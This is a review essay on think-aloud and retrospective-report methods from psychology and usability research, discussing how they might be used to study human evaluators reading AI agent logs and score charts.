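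Explaining can also hurt performance when events continue in the meantime. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe an experiment by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who had to give reasons for their actions did worse than those who worked silently, and those who only thought aloud fell in between, with no clear difference from either group. So the average benefit of explaining that Fox and colleagues found doesn't apply in every setting. An evaluator reading a saved log, however, can stop to explain without missing anything.

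### Reading graphs, using websites and searching for information

Evaluators spend much of their time reading charts of scores, so Ali and Peebles' experiment on reading graphs is especially relevant. They gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level. One group thought aloud while interpreting each graph. Another studied each graph silently for as long as they liked and then said what they had understood. The silent group interpreted significantly more graphs correctly.

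Ali and Peebles tested two other explanations. One extra group thought aloud alone in the room, in case the listener was the problem. Another thought aloud and then gave a summary, in case telling someone the finished interpretation helped. Both ranked closer to the ordinary think-aloud group than to the silent one, and Ali and Peebles conclude that talking itself impaired understanding. But each group had only 15 students, none of them experts. The researchers also judged understanding from what students said, so a student who understood a graph but explained it in fragments could have received a lower score. The summary should have corrected for this, and the group that gave one did rank slightly higher than the other two talking groups.

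The result is hard for Ericsson and Simon to explain because the instructions followed their guidelines and the graph stayed in view, so students had little to remember. If it applies to evaluators, someone who talks while reading a results chart may misread it more often than they would in silence. A researcher could then blame the chart or the evaluator for errors caused by thinking aloud.

MeasuringU has tested larger samples on everyday computer tasks. In 2022 it ran ten unmoderated studies in which people at home used a website for a task such as finding a hotel or a flight. The final sample had 423 people, 221 of whom thought aloud. Those who thought aloud took 17% longer on average than the others, or about 20% longer among people who completed the task successfully (337 seconds compared with 279). The difference varied a lot between studies; people thinking aloud were 7% faster in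 one and took 39% longer in another.

MeasuringU randomly assigned people to think aloud or work silently, but the groups may not have stayed comparable. Asking people to think aloud roughly doubled the dropout rate, and the firm excluded anyone in that condition who didn't speak. The people who remained may have been more patient or deliberate than average, which could explain part of the extra time. The same could happen with evaluators if the busiest ones, or those least willing to reason aloud in front of a stranger, decline to take part.

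MeasuringU also analyzed what people said in 27 of the recordings. They talked for only 37% of the time, and 27% of their talk was Level 3, even though no moderator was there to ask for reasons. They probably learned this from the instructions, because half of the 30-second training video consisted of Level 3 examples. A rough estimate that counts all the Level 3 talk as lost time attributes about half of the slowdown to it. The firm found that thinking aloud had little effect on the studies' other measures.

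For longer office work, the evidence is people's own impressions. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) had 44 university employees spend 30 minutes searching the web and taking notes about how gut bacteria affect health, then asked them whether thinking aloud had affected their approach. Ten people said it was unfamiliar or unnatural, eight that it divided their attention, and seven that it took extra time. Five said it made them check whether they understood what they were reading. One wrote that describing a search approach "made me second guess why I was doing it that way". Another took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid.

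Some of these accounts conflict, though they could all be true of different people. Some employees said talking helped them concentrate, while others said it broke their concentration. It kept some on topic but led one off on tangents. But Choi and Arguello had no silent group for comparison, and the employees were explaining what had influenced them, which is what people got wrong in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Their answers are better treated as a list of effects to test than as evidence that the effects occurred.

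### Asking evaluators why they trust a score

An evaluator who sees a score of zero may first assume that the agent can't do the task. If talking makes people reconsider their first impressions, a think-aloud study would overestimate how many faults evaluators normally catch.

In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) tested whether thinking aloud affects performance on the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, ten short questions that each invite a particular wrong answer. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people think "first", but the correct answer is "second". If thinking aloud generally made people more reflective, it should have improved their scores, but the researchers found no significant difference in correct or tempting wrong answers between people who thought aloud and people who didn't.

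They had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result more convincing, but the comparison involved only 99 people, 47 of them thinking aloud. (Another 102 took the test online, but all of them thought aloud.) Groups of this size have a good chance of revealing a difference of about half a standard deviation, but would often miss a smaller one. After every question, everyone, including the silent group, also had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which may have put both groups on their guard for the next question.

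Plain thinking aloud therefore seems unlikely to turn a careless evaluator into a careful one, although it did make people more accurate in the gambling task. The risk is greater when a moderator asks for reasons. Suppose an evaluator is about to accept the zero, and the moderator asks, "Why do you trust this score?" To answer, the evaluator opens two of the failed attempts, sees the same connection error in both, checks the network settings and finds that the sandbox had no network access. The recording shows an evaluator catching a serious fault, but without the question they would have reported that the agent lacked the ability.

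Nobody appears to have tested this on evaluators. The 27 studies of explanation make it plausible, but the question might also have the opposite effect if the evaluator settles for an answer that is easy to defend, such as "The agent tried ten times and failed." After saying that aloud, the evaluator may be less willing to go back and check.

Having evaluators rate their confidence in a score from 0 to 100, instead of thinking aloud, may also change how they work. Double and Birney review experiments in which confidence ratings changed how people performed on reasoning tests. In one of their own, with older adults, rating each answer improved the performance of people who were confident in their reasoning and impaired that of people who weren't, even after accounting for differences in ability. They suspect that the word "confident" reminds people of what they already believe about themselves.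 In a later experiment, replacing it with "likely" reduced the effect. Other studies, including one with general-knowledge questions, found no effect of confidence ratings. Asking "How likely is it that this score is wrong?" may be better, but it also introduces the idea that the score could be wrong.

A moderator can reduce the problem by asking about a verdict only after the evaluator has recorded it. The question can't affect that verdict, but it can affect the next one, because the evaluator now knows what interests the researcher. This is welcome if the aim is to help evaluators catch more faults, and a team could make the question part of its normal review. But a researcher who wants to learn how many faults evaluators catch now needs to know how they perform when nobody asks.

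That requires the silent group that Russo and colleagues recommended, which is hard to arrange with so few evaluators. Suppose 50% of silent evaluators and 70% of talking evaluators would find a planted fault. If each person judged one log, a study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be enough if each judged many logs, as Russo's students did with their problems. But the logs would then have to be short, and researchers would learn little about the effect of talking through a whole afternoon of reading.

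## Talking during the task or afterwards: comparisons from decision research and usability testing

Evaluators who talk while they read a log may read it differently than they would in silence. They could work silently and talk afterwards, but then the researcher depends on their memory. An evaluator who eventually works out that the sandbox was broken may forget the wrong guesses that came before, or describe them as if they had led directly to the answer.

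A cued retrospective report is meant to avoid both. The person works silently, then watches a replay, usually a screen recording, and says what they were thinking at each point. The replay can remind them of steps they would otherwise forget. But it shows only what they did, so they may still be guessing at their thoughts from the video rather than remembering them.

### Choices and puzzles

Kuusela and Paul (2000), in *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis*, compared people who talked while making a decision with people who reported on it afterwards. The concurrent protocols contained more segments, the short stretches of speech that researchers count and classify. They also revealed more of the steps between first seeing the problem and making the final choice, but the retrospective reports contained more statements about the choice itself.

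An evaluator who reports afterwards might therefore say plenty about why a score of zero was invalid and little about how they came to suspect it. Russo and colleagues similarly found that when students reported from memory, the steps they left out were mostly early ones. People may make the extra statements about the choice because they remember the end of a decision best, or because they are defending what they chose. Counting statements can't distinguish these explanations or show whether the statements are accurate.

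Van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2003), in *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols*, point out that Kuusela and Paul didn't give people a replay, and describe a 1983 experiment by Hoc and Leplat in which a replay seemed to help a lot. People put a set of letters in order on a computer screen, using only a few commands. One group talked while working. Another group worked first, gave an account from memory, and then thought aloud while watching a replay of all their steps, which the computer had logged. The accounts from memory had so many gaps and distortions that Hoc and Leplat advised against using them. The reports given during the replay were similar to those from people who had talked while working.

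A log of an evaluator's clicks could serve as a replay in the same way, but it would be less complete. Every move in the letter puzzle was a command, so the log captured the whole solution. Much of an evaluator's work is reading, which produces few clicks.

### A library catalogue

Van den Haak and colleagues tested whether having users talk during a task or afterwards affects what researchers learn about software. They asked 40 communication students at the University of Twente to do seven searches in another university's online library catalogue, which none of them had used. One search was to find how many Dutch publications on Shakespeare the catalogue held. Half of the students thought aloud while searching. The others searched in silence, then watched a video of their session and commented on it.

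The researchers looked for problems in what students did and said. They counted a problem when a student left the best route to the answer or voiced, for example, doubt or annoyance. They found 72 different problems. The table gives the average number per student.

| Where the problem appeared | Talked while searching | Talked over the video |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the student's actions | 6.7 | 4.0 |
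| Only in the student's speech | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| In both | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Total | 13.9 | 13.6 |

The totals are almost the same, but the students who talked while searching mentioned, on average, only half a problem each that the researchers couldn't have seen on the screen. Those who talked over the video mentioned 4.5 each. Van den Haak and colleagues suggest that these students had attention to spare, so they could also comment on things that hadn't held them up.

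The talking students also ran into more trouble. Adding the first and third rows gives 13.4 problems visible in their actions, compared with 9.1 for the silent students. They also completed fewer searches, an average of 2.6 compared with 3.3. So thinking aloud probably caused some of the difficulties that the researchers then counted as faults in the catalogue. The students didn't seem to notice this. In a questionnaire, the talking students rated their way of working as closer to normal than the silent students did. However, the silent students answered after watching themselves on video, which may have affected their ratings.

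The searches were hard (students failed about 60% of them), and van den Haak and colleagues suspect that the difficulty left people with little capacity to talk. They also caution that a catalogue search breaks up easily into visible steps. A researcher would need speech much more when watching an evaluator read an agent transcript, because the evaluator can scroll for ten minutes and misunderstand it without clicking on anything wrong.

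Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, pooled 42 comparisons from 29 articles. On average, people completed about as many tasks with either method, so the lower success rate in the catalogue experiment may not be typical. Talking during the task did make people slower. Researchers also found about as many problems on average with either method, but results varied widely between studies. When Alshammari and colleagues tested a university website, they found 16.8 problems per person with concurrent talk and 9.0 with retrospective talk. In one of van den Haak's later experiments, the figures were 13.1 with concurrent talk and 16.0 with retrospective talk.

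Even the contrast in the table above doesn't always appear. Alhadreti and Mayhew found that speech alone revealed 2.65 problems per person when people talked during the task and 1.00 when they talked afterwards, but Hertzum found no reliable difference across the five studies that made this distinction.

The amount people say varies just as much. In a study by McDonald and colleagues, people made 156 remarks on average while working and 31 afterwards. Hyrskykari and colleagues counted 66 remarks from people who talked while working and 267 from people who talked afterwards. McDonald's participants saw no replay and had already talked through the tasks once, whereas Hyrskykari's watched a video with their eye movements drawn on it. So Kuusela and Paul might have counted more retrospective segments if they had shown people a replay.

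Hertzum did find that people who talk afterwards give more explanations and suggest more design changes than people who talk during the task. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, these remarks are mostly Level 3 speech. They come too late to change how the person did the task, but they may describe what the person thinks afterwards rather than what they thought while doing it.

### Checking reports against eye movements

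Researchers can check part of a cued report if they know where the person was looking. Guan, Lee, Cuddihy and Ramey (2006) tracked participants' eyes during simple and complex computer tasks, then played back the screen recording and asked them to talk through what they had done. Participants learned about the report only after finishing the tasks, so they had no reason to memorise anything for it.

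According to Hertzum's summary, 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned matched those they had looked at. Another 9% were misstatements, in which people inserted an element between ones they had looked at. The remaining 3% were fabrications, meaning elements that didn't appear in the eye-movement record, so people rarely made things up, at least about where they had looked.

However, *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, which reviews the experiment, reports that 47% of the time, people failed to mention elements they had looked at. They may have forgotten these elements or thought them not worth mentioning. So, as with concurrent talk, an evaluator who doesn't mention a timeout message may still have seen it.

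The 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the replay showed people where they had clicked, so they could name some elements correctly without remembering them. An eye tracker can confirm only that someone looked at something. If an evaluator watches the replay and says, "Here I was wondering whether the network was down," the eye-movement record may show that they were looking at the timeout message, but it can't confirm what they were thinking.

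Asking people directly whether they saw something can fill some of the gaps. In an experiment from the same article, people looked at 20 popular homepages for seven seconds each and then said whether they had noticed certain elements. On average, their eyes had rested 2.3 times on the elements they were sure they had noticed and 0.9 times on those they were sure they hadn't. According to the article, such answers are reliable, although this depends on the question's wording and subject. People were better at reporting on images and navigation links than on things like search boxes. However, they answered within seconds of seeing each page, and an evaluator would have to remember for longer.

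### When the task lasts a day

If reports fade with time, asking for them sooner may help. *Retrospective protocols in usability testing* (Willis and McDonald, 2016) tested this with 24 people who each used two museum websites. On one site, they gave a cued report after each of six tasks. On the other, they did all six tasks before giving any reports. They knew in both cases that they would have to report.

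People gave more detail when they reported after each task than when they reported on all six at the end. The median number of explanations for actions was 12.5 rather than 8.5, and people also described more of their steps. In interviews, 15 of the 24 said they had been aware of generalising when they reported at the end. One person couldn't remember where one task had finished and the next had started.

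But reporting straight after each task also changed the work, even though everyone did the tasks in silence. People took 144 seconds per task when they reported straight after each one, and 121 seconds when they reported at the end of the session. They also clicked more and took more wrong turns when reporting after each task. Some said they had been trying to memorise what they were doing. Others had explored more, and one had looked for things to do "so that I wasn't sitting in silence" during the report. The breaks between tasks may also have slowed people down. Since everyone expected to report at some point, the experiment can't show whether reporting at the end of the session changes the work too.

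Another problem was that people learned from the replay. Fourteen noticed something in the video that they had missed while working, and three used it in a later task. This casts some doubt on the 4.5 extra problems per student in the catalogue experiment, because students may have been commenting on faults they first saw in the video. An evaluator who watches a replay between two agent transcripts might notice the missing network connection in the video, then look for it in the next transcript.

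Waiting longer to collect a report does not always seem to matter. Ohnemus and Biers compared reports given immediately with reports given 24 hours later, and Hertzum notes that they found no difference in how long people talked or how useful their remarks were to designers. This is weak evidence about accuracy, though, because a designer can learn something useful from an inaccurate memory.

No experiment that Hertzum reviewed seems to have had people work for close to a full day. In the nine comparisons that reported time on task, the averages ranged from about 7 to 50 minutes. We have to use these short tasks, and what Ericsson and Simon wrote about memory, to infer what happens when an evaluator reads logs all day.

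An evaluator reporting afterwards would probably forget more than people did in the experiments, because the evaluator would have many similar failures to keep apart. The evaluator would probably also change the account more to fit what they learned later, since people in a short test have less time to find out which of their guesses was right. By evening the evaluator knows that the sandbox was broken, and a vague unease at ten in the morning can easily become "I suspected the network from the start".

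A replay would help less with a task that lasts a day, if only because of its length. In one test that Hertzum includes, of a healthcare system, people worked silently for 41 minutes on average, and the session with the cued report took 87 minutes in total. At that rate, six hours of reading would mean almost seven more hours of watching and talking. Researchers can record screens for that long, as METR has done with software developers, but few evaluators would sit through all of it again. The researcher would have to choose clips, and the choice would give evaluators hints. For example, an evaluator who sees the moment when they opened the network settings will guess that the network matters.

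Recordings of people reading may also do little to help them remember what they were thinking. Willis and McDonald describe a later experiment in which van den Haak and colleagues heard fewer problems in retrospective reports than they had before. They attributed this partly to websites that required a lot of reading, since a video of someone reading offers few memory cues. Showing eye movements on the video might help evaluators remember which lines they had stopped at, but the evidence from usability tests is mixed. One study found that seeing eye movements helped people recall details, while another found that it made no difference to the problems researchers identified.

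Talking all day avoids relying on memory, but nobody appears to have measured how it affects the work over so many hours. A researcher could also collect short reports at intervals. Going by Willis and McDonald's results, these would probably capture more detail than one long report in the evening, but would be more likely to change how the evaluator works between reports.

### How usability professionals use the method

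Most professionals who run think-aloud sessions don't follow Ericsson and Simon's instructions. Boren and Ramey (2000), in *Thinking aloud*, found that usability professionals cited the theory to justify their method but departed from it by, for example, asking people to clarify remarks or reflect on what they had done. The rules may be hard to follow even for moderators who try. Van den Haak and colleagues mention a 1991 experiment by Wright and Monk that was meant to compare strict moderating with a looser style, but failed because none of the moderators in the strict group kept to the rules.

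Boren and Ramey proposed a different theoretical basis for usability tests, drawing on speech genres, which are kinds of talk with their own conventions about who says what to whom. On this view, a person thinking aloud is talking to a listener, and a moderator who behaves as if nobody were there is breaking the conventions of conversation. Boren and Ramey would therefore let moderators interact more, as long as they avoided introducing new ideas. Smagorinsky had made a similar point about the listener, but Boren and Ramey's reasons were more practical, because usability professionals want to improve a product rather than study thinking, as psychologists do.

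Practice still differed widely from theory in 2018, when an international survey, *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, collected answers from 197 professionals. Of the 169 who used thinking aloud, 78% asked participants questions during sessions, and 61% almost never gave them a practice task. Only 7% asked only for the thoughts that came naturally to mind. Most also asked for feelings and feedback, and a third asked for design recommendations. Among the 169, 91% used concurrent talk in at least half of their tests, compared with 39% for retrospective talk. The researchers recruited through a professional association and social media, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession, but the departures from theory are too common for the sample to explain them.

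*Talking About Thinking Aloud* reports interviews with nine UK practitioners who ask questions during tests. They knew that questions change behaviour, but most weren't very worried about it. They were looking for faults in a product, and a designer can't learn what to change just from seeing someone click the wrong button, so they asked what the person had expected to happen. They preferred to ask before the person saw the next screen, because afterwards people tend to report what happened as what they had expected.

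Moderators also had practical reasons for speaking during the task. Suitable participants are hard to find, so moderators wanted to learn as much as possible from each one, and they sometimes had to explain parts of a prototype that didn't work yet. Several thought a usability test could never show natural behaviour anyway, because people persist with tasks they would abandon at home and are being watched even if the moderator says nothing. Some practitioners compensated by noting which successes had needed a prompt, or by checking their findings against records of how people used the live website.

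This defence is reasonable when the aim is to find faults. If a question reveals why a label misled someone, the designer can fix the label, even if the question affected the rest of the session. But 51% of the professionals in the survey also used thinking aloud to measure performance, such as how many people complete a task, and the defence doesn't cover that use. Even when the aim is only to find faults, the catalogue experiment suggests that talking may cause some of them.

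The UK AI Security Institute could use the looser style to improve Inspect's log viewer. If a moderator's question leads an evaluator to spend five minutes looking for the network setting, the developers learn that it is hard to find and can move it, even if the evaluator would never have looked for it unprompted.

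## Judgment that experts do not put into words: reverse engineers, surgeons and insight problems

The researcher hears only what evaluators put into words, whether they talk while they work or afterwards. An experienced evaluator may stop partway through an agent transcript and say "that looks wrong" well before they can say why. Such a remark draws on what psychologists call tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgment that people use but cannot readily describe.

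People use the term "tacit knowledge" for at least three things, all of which an evaluator leaves unsaid while thinking aloud. The first is automated steps, which a person used to do deliberately and, after long practice, now does without noticing. Ericsson and Simon compared this to running a compiled program. The second is perceptual recognition, which means seeing at once what something is, as with a familiar face, without being able to list the features that gave it away. The third is knowledge that nobody asked about. An evaluator may know that a certain sandbox drops connections on busy days and never mention it, because everyone on the team knows. This isn't really tacit, since the evaluator could explain it in a sentence, but a researcher listening to the recording can't tell the difference.

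### Reverse engineers repeat their own work

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code, usually to find security flaws or understand malware. Like evaluators with long agent transcripts, they have far too much to read, so a large part of their skill is knowing what to skip.

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied 16 reverse engineers with 3 to 21 years of experience. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the original steps with the same tools, including the steps that had led nowhere. All shared their screens except one, who couldn't for technical reasons. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, although the original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

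The researchers asked people to repeat the work because experts leave out automatic steps when they describe it from memory. The interviewer could see these steps on the screen and ask about them. His six years of professional experience in reverse engineering helped him follow the work and know what to ask.

His questions came from a modified version of the critical decision method, a structured interview in which an expert recounts one past incident and the interviewer pauses at important points to ask about them. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, used the method to study how experts decide by recognising a situation. On this theory, experts quickly judge a situation by its resemblance to earlier ones. Researchers have applied the theory to firefighters, military officers and medical professionals, among others.

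Votipka and colleagues prepared different questions for different moments. When a participant chose between two actions, the interviewer asked how they had decided. When a participant guessed something about the program, he asked why the guess might be true and how they had tested it. When a participant recognised what some code did without working through it, he asked "Why did this stand out to you?" and how they knew it wasn't something else.

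The researchers described three phases of work, based on the answers and the recordings. Reverse engineers first get an overview, and 15 of the 16 did this by listing the program's readable text and the system functions it called. They then scan the promising parts for beacons, which are patterns that reveal what a piece of code does. In the third phase they answer specific questions with small experiments, mostly by running the program under chosen conditions, and return to scanning with what they have learned. Participants read code line by line only when it was simple or hard to run, and the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way.

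The scanning phase depends heavily on recognition. A malware analyst noticed the names of several well-known websites, then code that tried to connect to each one, then a check on the result. He concluded that the malware was testing whether it had an internet connection, because he had often seen this before. Another participant was reading a short function line by line when he saw numbers running from 0 to 51 and a variable called "hold". He realised the code represented a deck of cards for a poker game, and stopped reading.

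Other remarks were rules that people could state easily. One participant ignored any function that the program used in a hundred places, since it was probably an error check. Another started with the largest functions when she had no better idea. Someone thinking aloud might follow such a rule for an hour without mentioning it, so in these cases the interviewer may only have needed to ask.

It is less clear what the questions reveal about recognition. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, "Why did this stand out to you?" is a Level 3 request. The malware analyst could point to the website names on the screen, so his explanation fits the code, but those names may not be what first caught his eye. He also already knew what the program did, so a line may have stood out on the repeat because he had learned that it mattered. Votipka and colleagues believe that repeating the work had little effect, but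 they had no comparison group to test this. Their counts also don't separate what participants volunteered from what they said when asked, so we can't tell how much the questioning added.

Researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by giving people a program they have never seen. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 33 expert and 39 novice reverse engineers analysing two such programs, for a total of 16,325 minutes, or almost four hours per person. Researchers can use recordings like these to measure how experts and novices differ in strategy without relying on anyone's account of it. But like a log of clicks, a recording can't show whether an expert who skips a block of code recognised it or missed it.

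Secrecy limited the interviews too. Several of Votipka's participants couldn't demonstrate confidential steps, and three used practice programs because they couldn't show any of their normal work. Evaluators who test unreleased models would often be in the same position.

### Steps that surgeons leave out

Studies of surgeons give a rough idea of how much experts leave unsaid. These studies use cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for recording the knowledge and decisions behind a skill as well as the visible actions. The critical decision method is one of them.

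For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed these experts and three more surgeons about the procedure, and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. They then used transcripts of the lessons to mark which steps each teacher had left out.

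| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The teachers often mentioned an action without explaining it, and they said how to perform only 13% of the actions on the list. In the interviews, they described 44% of all the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% after.

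The scoring behind such figures doesn't establish that expertise is unconscious, though people often quote them as evidence that it is. For instance, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* says that medical experts leave out about 70% of decisions and that researchers think this knowledge is predominantly unconscious. But the surgeons described about 11 of the 46 steps only after someone prompted them, so they were able to put those steps into words. The list of steps also seems to have come from interviews, which would mean that at least one surgeon had described each step. Knowledge that no surgeon can express would then be missing from the list and wouldn't count as an omission.

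Other omissions may be unrelated to awareness. The researchers scored transcripts of speech, so a teacher who silently demonstrated a step would presumably have received no credit for it. A surgeon may also have skipped a step because they do the operation differently. The 73% figure is also very rough, because it comes from only three teachers and five decisions.

The surgeons were also teaching or recalling a procedure, not thinking aloud while they performed it. An evaluator who thinks aloud has the agent transcript in view and can comment on each thing as it comes up, so the surgeons' results don't show that a think-aloud study misses 70% of evaluators' decisions. Still, having the task at hand may not be enough. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how they insert a shunt into the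 femoral artery in the thigh: unaided recall, recall with a simulation, and cognitive task analysis. The cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70% more complete.

A longer description isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who are asked more questions have more chances to invent something. The extra material does seem to help learners, which is one reason to take it seriously. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis had a large benefit, almost 0.9 standard deviations. But a description could help learners without being accurate. A surgeon could work out a sensible rule during the interview, and students could benefit from it, even if the surgeon has never followed it.

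### When describing something makes it harder to judge

Besides leaving things out, talking might interfere with judgments that don't depend on words. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face they had seen were later worse at recognising it than people who hadn't described it, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the surface*, explain that talking directs attention to things that are easy to describe, such as the features of a face, and away from the relations between those features.

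Describing a face may harm recognition by shifting people towards a way of thinking that doesn't suit the next task. Poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) points out that many experiments found no link between how well people described a face and how well they recognised it, and that the harm can extend to faces they never described.

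Something similar can happen with judgments of quality. In an experiment by Wilson and Schooler, people tasted and rated strawberry jams. Their ratings agreed quite well with those of professional tasters, but there was little agreement when people had first written down reasons for their preferences. Those who wrote down reasons seemed to rate the jams on whatever they had found to write about.

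Judging faces and jams is very different from reading logs, but Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, looked for the same effect in problem solving. They used insight problems, in which the obvious approach fails and the answer tends to come suddenly. In one, a dealer is offered a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." and knows at once that it is a fake. Nobody alive at the time could have dated a coin by the birth of Christ, but solvers have to stop thinking about bronze and dealers before this occurs to them.

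In the first two experiments, the researchers interrupted students after two minutes. Some then wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and others did a crossword. In the second experiment, those who wrote solved 37% of the problems, compared with 48% for those who did the crossword and 51% for a group that nobody interrupted. So the writing, rather than the break, lowered performance. The writing group seemed to be behind even before the interruption, perhaps because they knew they would have to report, though this early difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

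The last two experiments are a more serious challenge to Ericsson and Simon, because they used ordinary think-aloud instructions. Schooler and colleagues told students to say whatever crossed their minds and "Try not to plan what to say", and reminded them to keep talking if they were silent for 15 seconds. Students worked on three insight problems and three problems that they could solve step by step. In the fourth experiment, talking lowered the solution rate by 35 percentage points on the insight problems but changed it by less than two points on the others. The pattern was the same in the third experiment.

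Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. Talking didn't hurt performance on the step-by-step problems, which were at least as hard as the insight problems, so a drain on attention doesn't explain the effect. Students who solved the insight problems while talking didn't need more time, so slowing down doesn't explain it either. The researchers also tested whether students were embarrassed to give up an approach they had just described to an experimenter. They told another group that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should consider a different one, but talking still lowered this group's performance on the insight problems by 22 points.

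The advice also had an effect that the researchers hadn't predicted. Among students who received it, talking lowered performance on the step-by-step problems too, by 29 points, while students who worked in silence did about as well as before. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the advice made people search for a hidden trick in ordinary problems, and that talking disrupts this kind of search. If they are right, telling evaluators "some of these logs contain faults" could make thinking aloud more harmful. The evidence for this is limited, though, because it comes from one unexpected result in groups of about 20 students.

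The size of the main effect is also doubtful. For the last two experiments, the researchers chose the three insight problems that had shown the strongest effect of verbalization in the first two experiments. The effect appeared again in new students, so it is probably real for those problems, but it is likely to be smaller for insight problems in general. Later researchers haven't always found the effect.

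In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, Ericsson (2002) replied that the experiments on verbal overshadowing don't let people speak freely. In the face experiments, participants had to describe each feature in as much detail as possible and keep going for five minutes. He blames the harm on this prescribed description, not on the spontaneous expression of thoughts.

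The reply explains the face results well. It also explains the results for jams, where people had to give reasons, and for the first two insight experiments, where they had to write about their strategies. It doesn't explain the other two insight experiments, because nobody told those students what to say. Ali and Peebles, whose students read graphs less accurately while thinking aloud, note that only a handful of studies have found such effects while following Ericsson and Simon's rules. Those two insight experiments are among the few. The near-zero average effect in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* doesn't rule out such exceptions.

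Schooler and colleagues agree with the other side that talking does harm mainly when people try to report something they wouldn't normally attend to. The two sides differ on whether people do this only when told to. A reminder to keep talking may be enough to make them do it. Helen Durkin observed in 1937 that people often go quiet just before they solve an insight problem, so a moderator who breaks the silence after 15 seconds may interrupt them when they are about to solve it.

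### Which method reaches what

The table compares three ways of studying an expert. Apart from the results on surgeons, the comparison is based mostly on how the methods work, not on experiments that compare them directly.

| What goes unsaid | Thinking aloud | Critical decision method | Observation without questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated steps | Mostly misses them | Recovers some, especially if the expert repeats the task | Records those that involve a visible action |
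| Perceptual recognition | Often catches the verdict, seldom the features behind it | Produces likely features, some of them guesses | Shows where the expert stopped or looked |
| Knowledge nobody asked about | Catches it only if it comes to mind during the task | Reaches it well if the interviewer knows what to ask | Misses it, or shows only its effects |

Perceptual recognition is the hardest of these to study, and researchers have tried combining methods. In *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four experienced trauma team leaders wore eye-tracking glasses during ten real resuscitations. After each one, the leader watched the recording of their own view and eye movements and answered questions about it. With this method, the doctor doesn't have to talk during an emergency, and the interviewer can ask about specific moments.

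### An agent transcript that looks wrong

Suppose an agent solves a capture-the-flag task in four commands and the harness marks the solution correct. The evaluator reads the transcript, stops at the third command and says, "Hm. No. That looks wrong." Half a minute later they add, "It went straight to the right file." The agent never listed the directory, so it may have known the answer beforehand.

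Thinking aloud is valuable here because it records the order of the evaluator's statements. The evaluator gave the verdict before the reason, which suggests that they recognised something rather than worked it out. If they had reported it that evening instead, they would probably have put the reason first.

A moderator's natural question during that half minute, "What looks wrong?", is risky if reading a log is like tasting jam. The evaluator may name the oddity that is easiest to describe, such as a strangely worded message, and spend the next ten minutes on it. The size of the risk depends on the task. Comparing settings or counting errors is more like the step-by-step problems, where talking did not affect performance. Realising that a correct score is suspicious requires giving up the obvious interpretation, as the coin problem does.

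After the verdict, the moderator can return to the third command and use the critical decision method to ask what the evaluator had just seen, why it stood out, and how they knew the agent hadn't made a lucky guess. The answers may bring out knowledge that nobody would otherwise have mentioned, such as that agents in this harness almost always list the directory first. But hindsight can affect the answers if the evaluator has since found the leaked answer online. If they say that the missing listing made them suspicious, a log showing that they scrolled back to the beginning before they spoke would fit that explanation, but it would also fit several others.

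Researchers could test the evaluator's explanation by adding an ordinary directory listing to the agent transcript, then giving the original to some evaluators and the altered version to others with similar experience. If the missing listing causes the suspicion, fewer evaluators should object to the altered version. Nisbett and Bellows similarly varied the details of a job application. The test would require more evaluators than most teams have, and a negative result would be hard to interpret, because an expert may react to several small oddities at once and still feel uneasy when one of them is gone.

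## Practitioners observed using evaluation software: fairness toolkits and EvalGen

Two studies recorded people using software made for evaluating AI systems. They are more directly relevant than the studies of surgeons and reverse engineers, who can only stand in for evaluators. One, from 2022, is about toolkits for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly. The other, from 2024, is about EvalGen, a prototype for building automatic checks on language model output. Both are dated, since the first predates ChatGPT and the second used GPT-4 to check the output of GPT-3.5. They are still useful for working out which findings came from what people said, which from what they did on the screen, and which from their answers to questions.

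### Eleven people and two fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit is a code library with metrics that measure unwanted bias in a dataset or model, and algorithms that try to reduce it. Earlier research on how people use these toolkits had relied on interviews and surveys. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave practitioners a task instead. They chose two well-known toolkits, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

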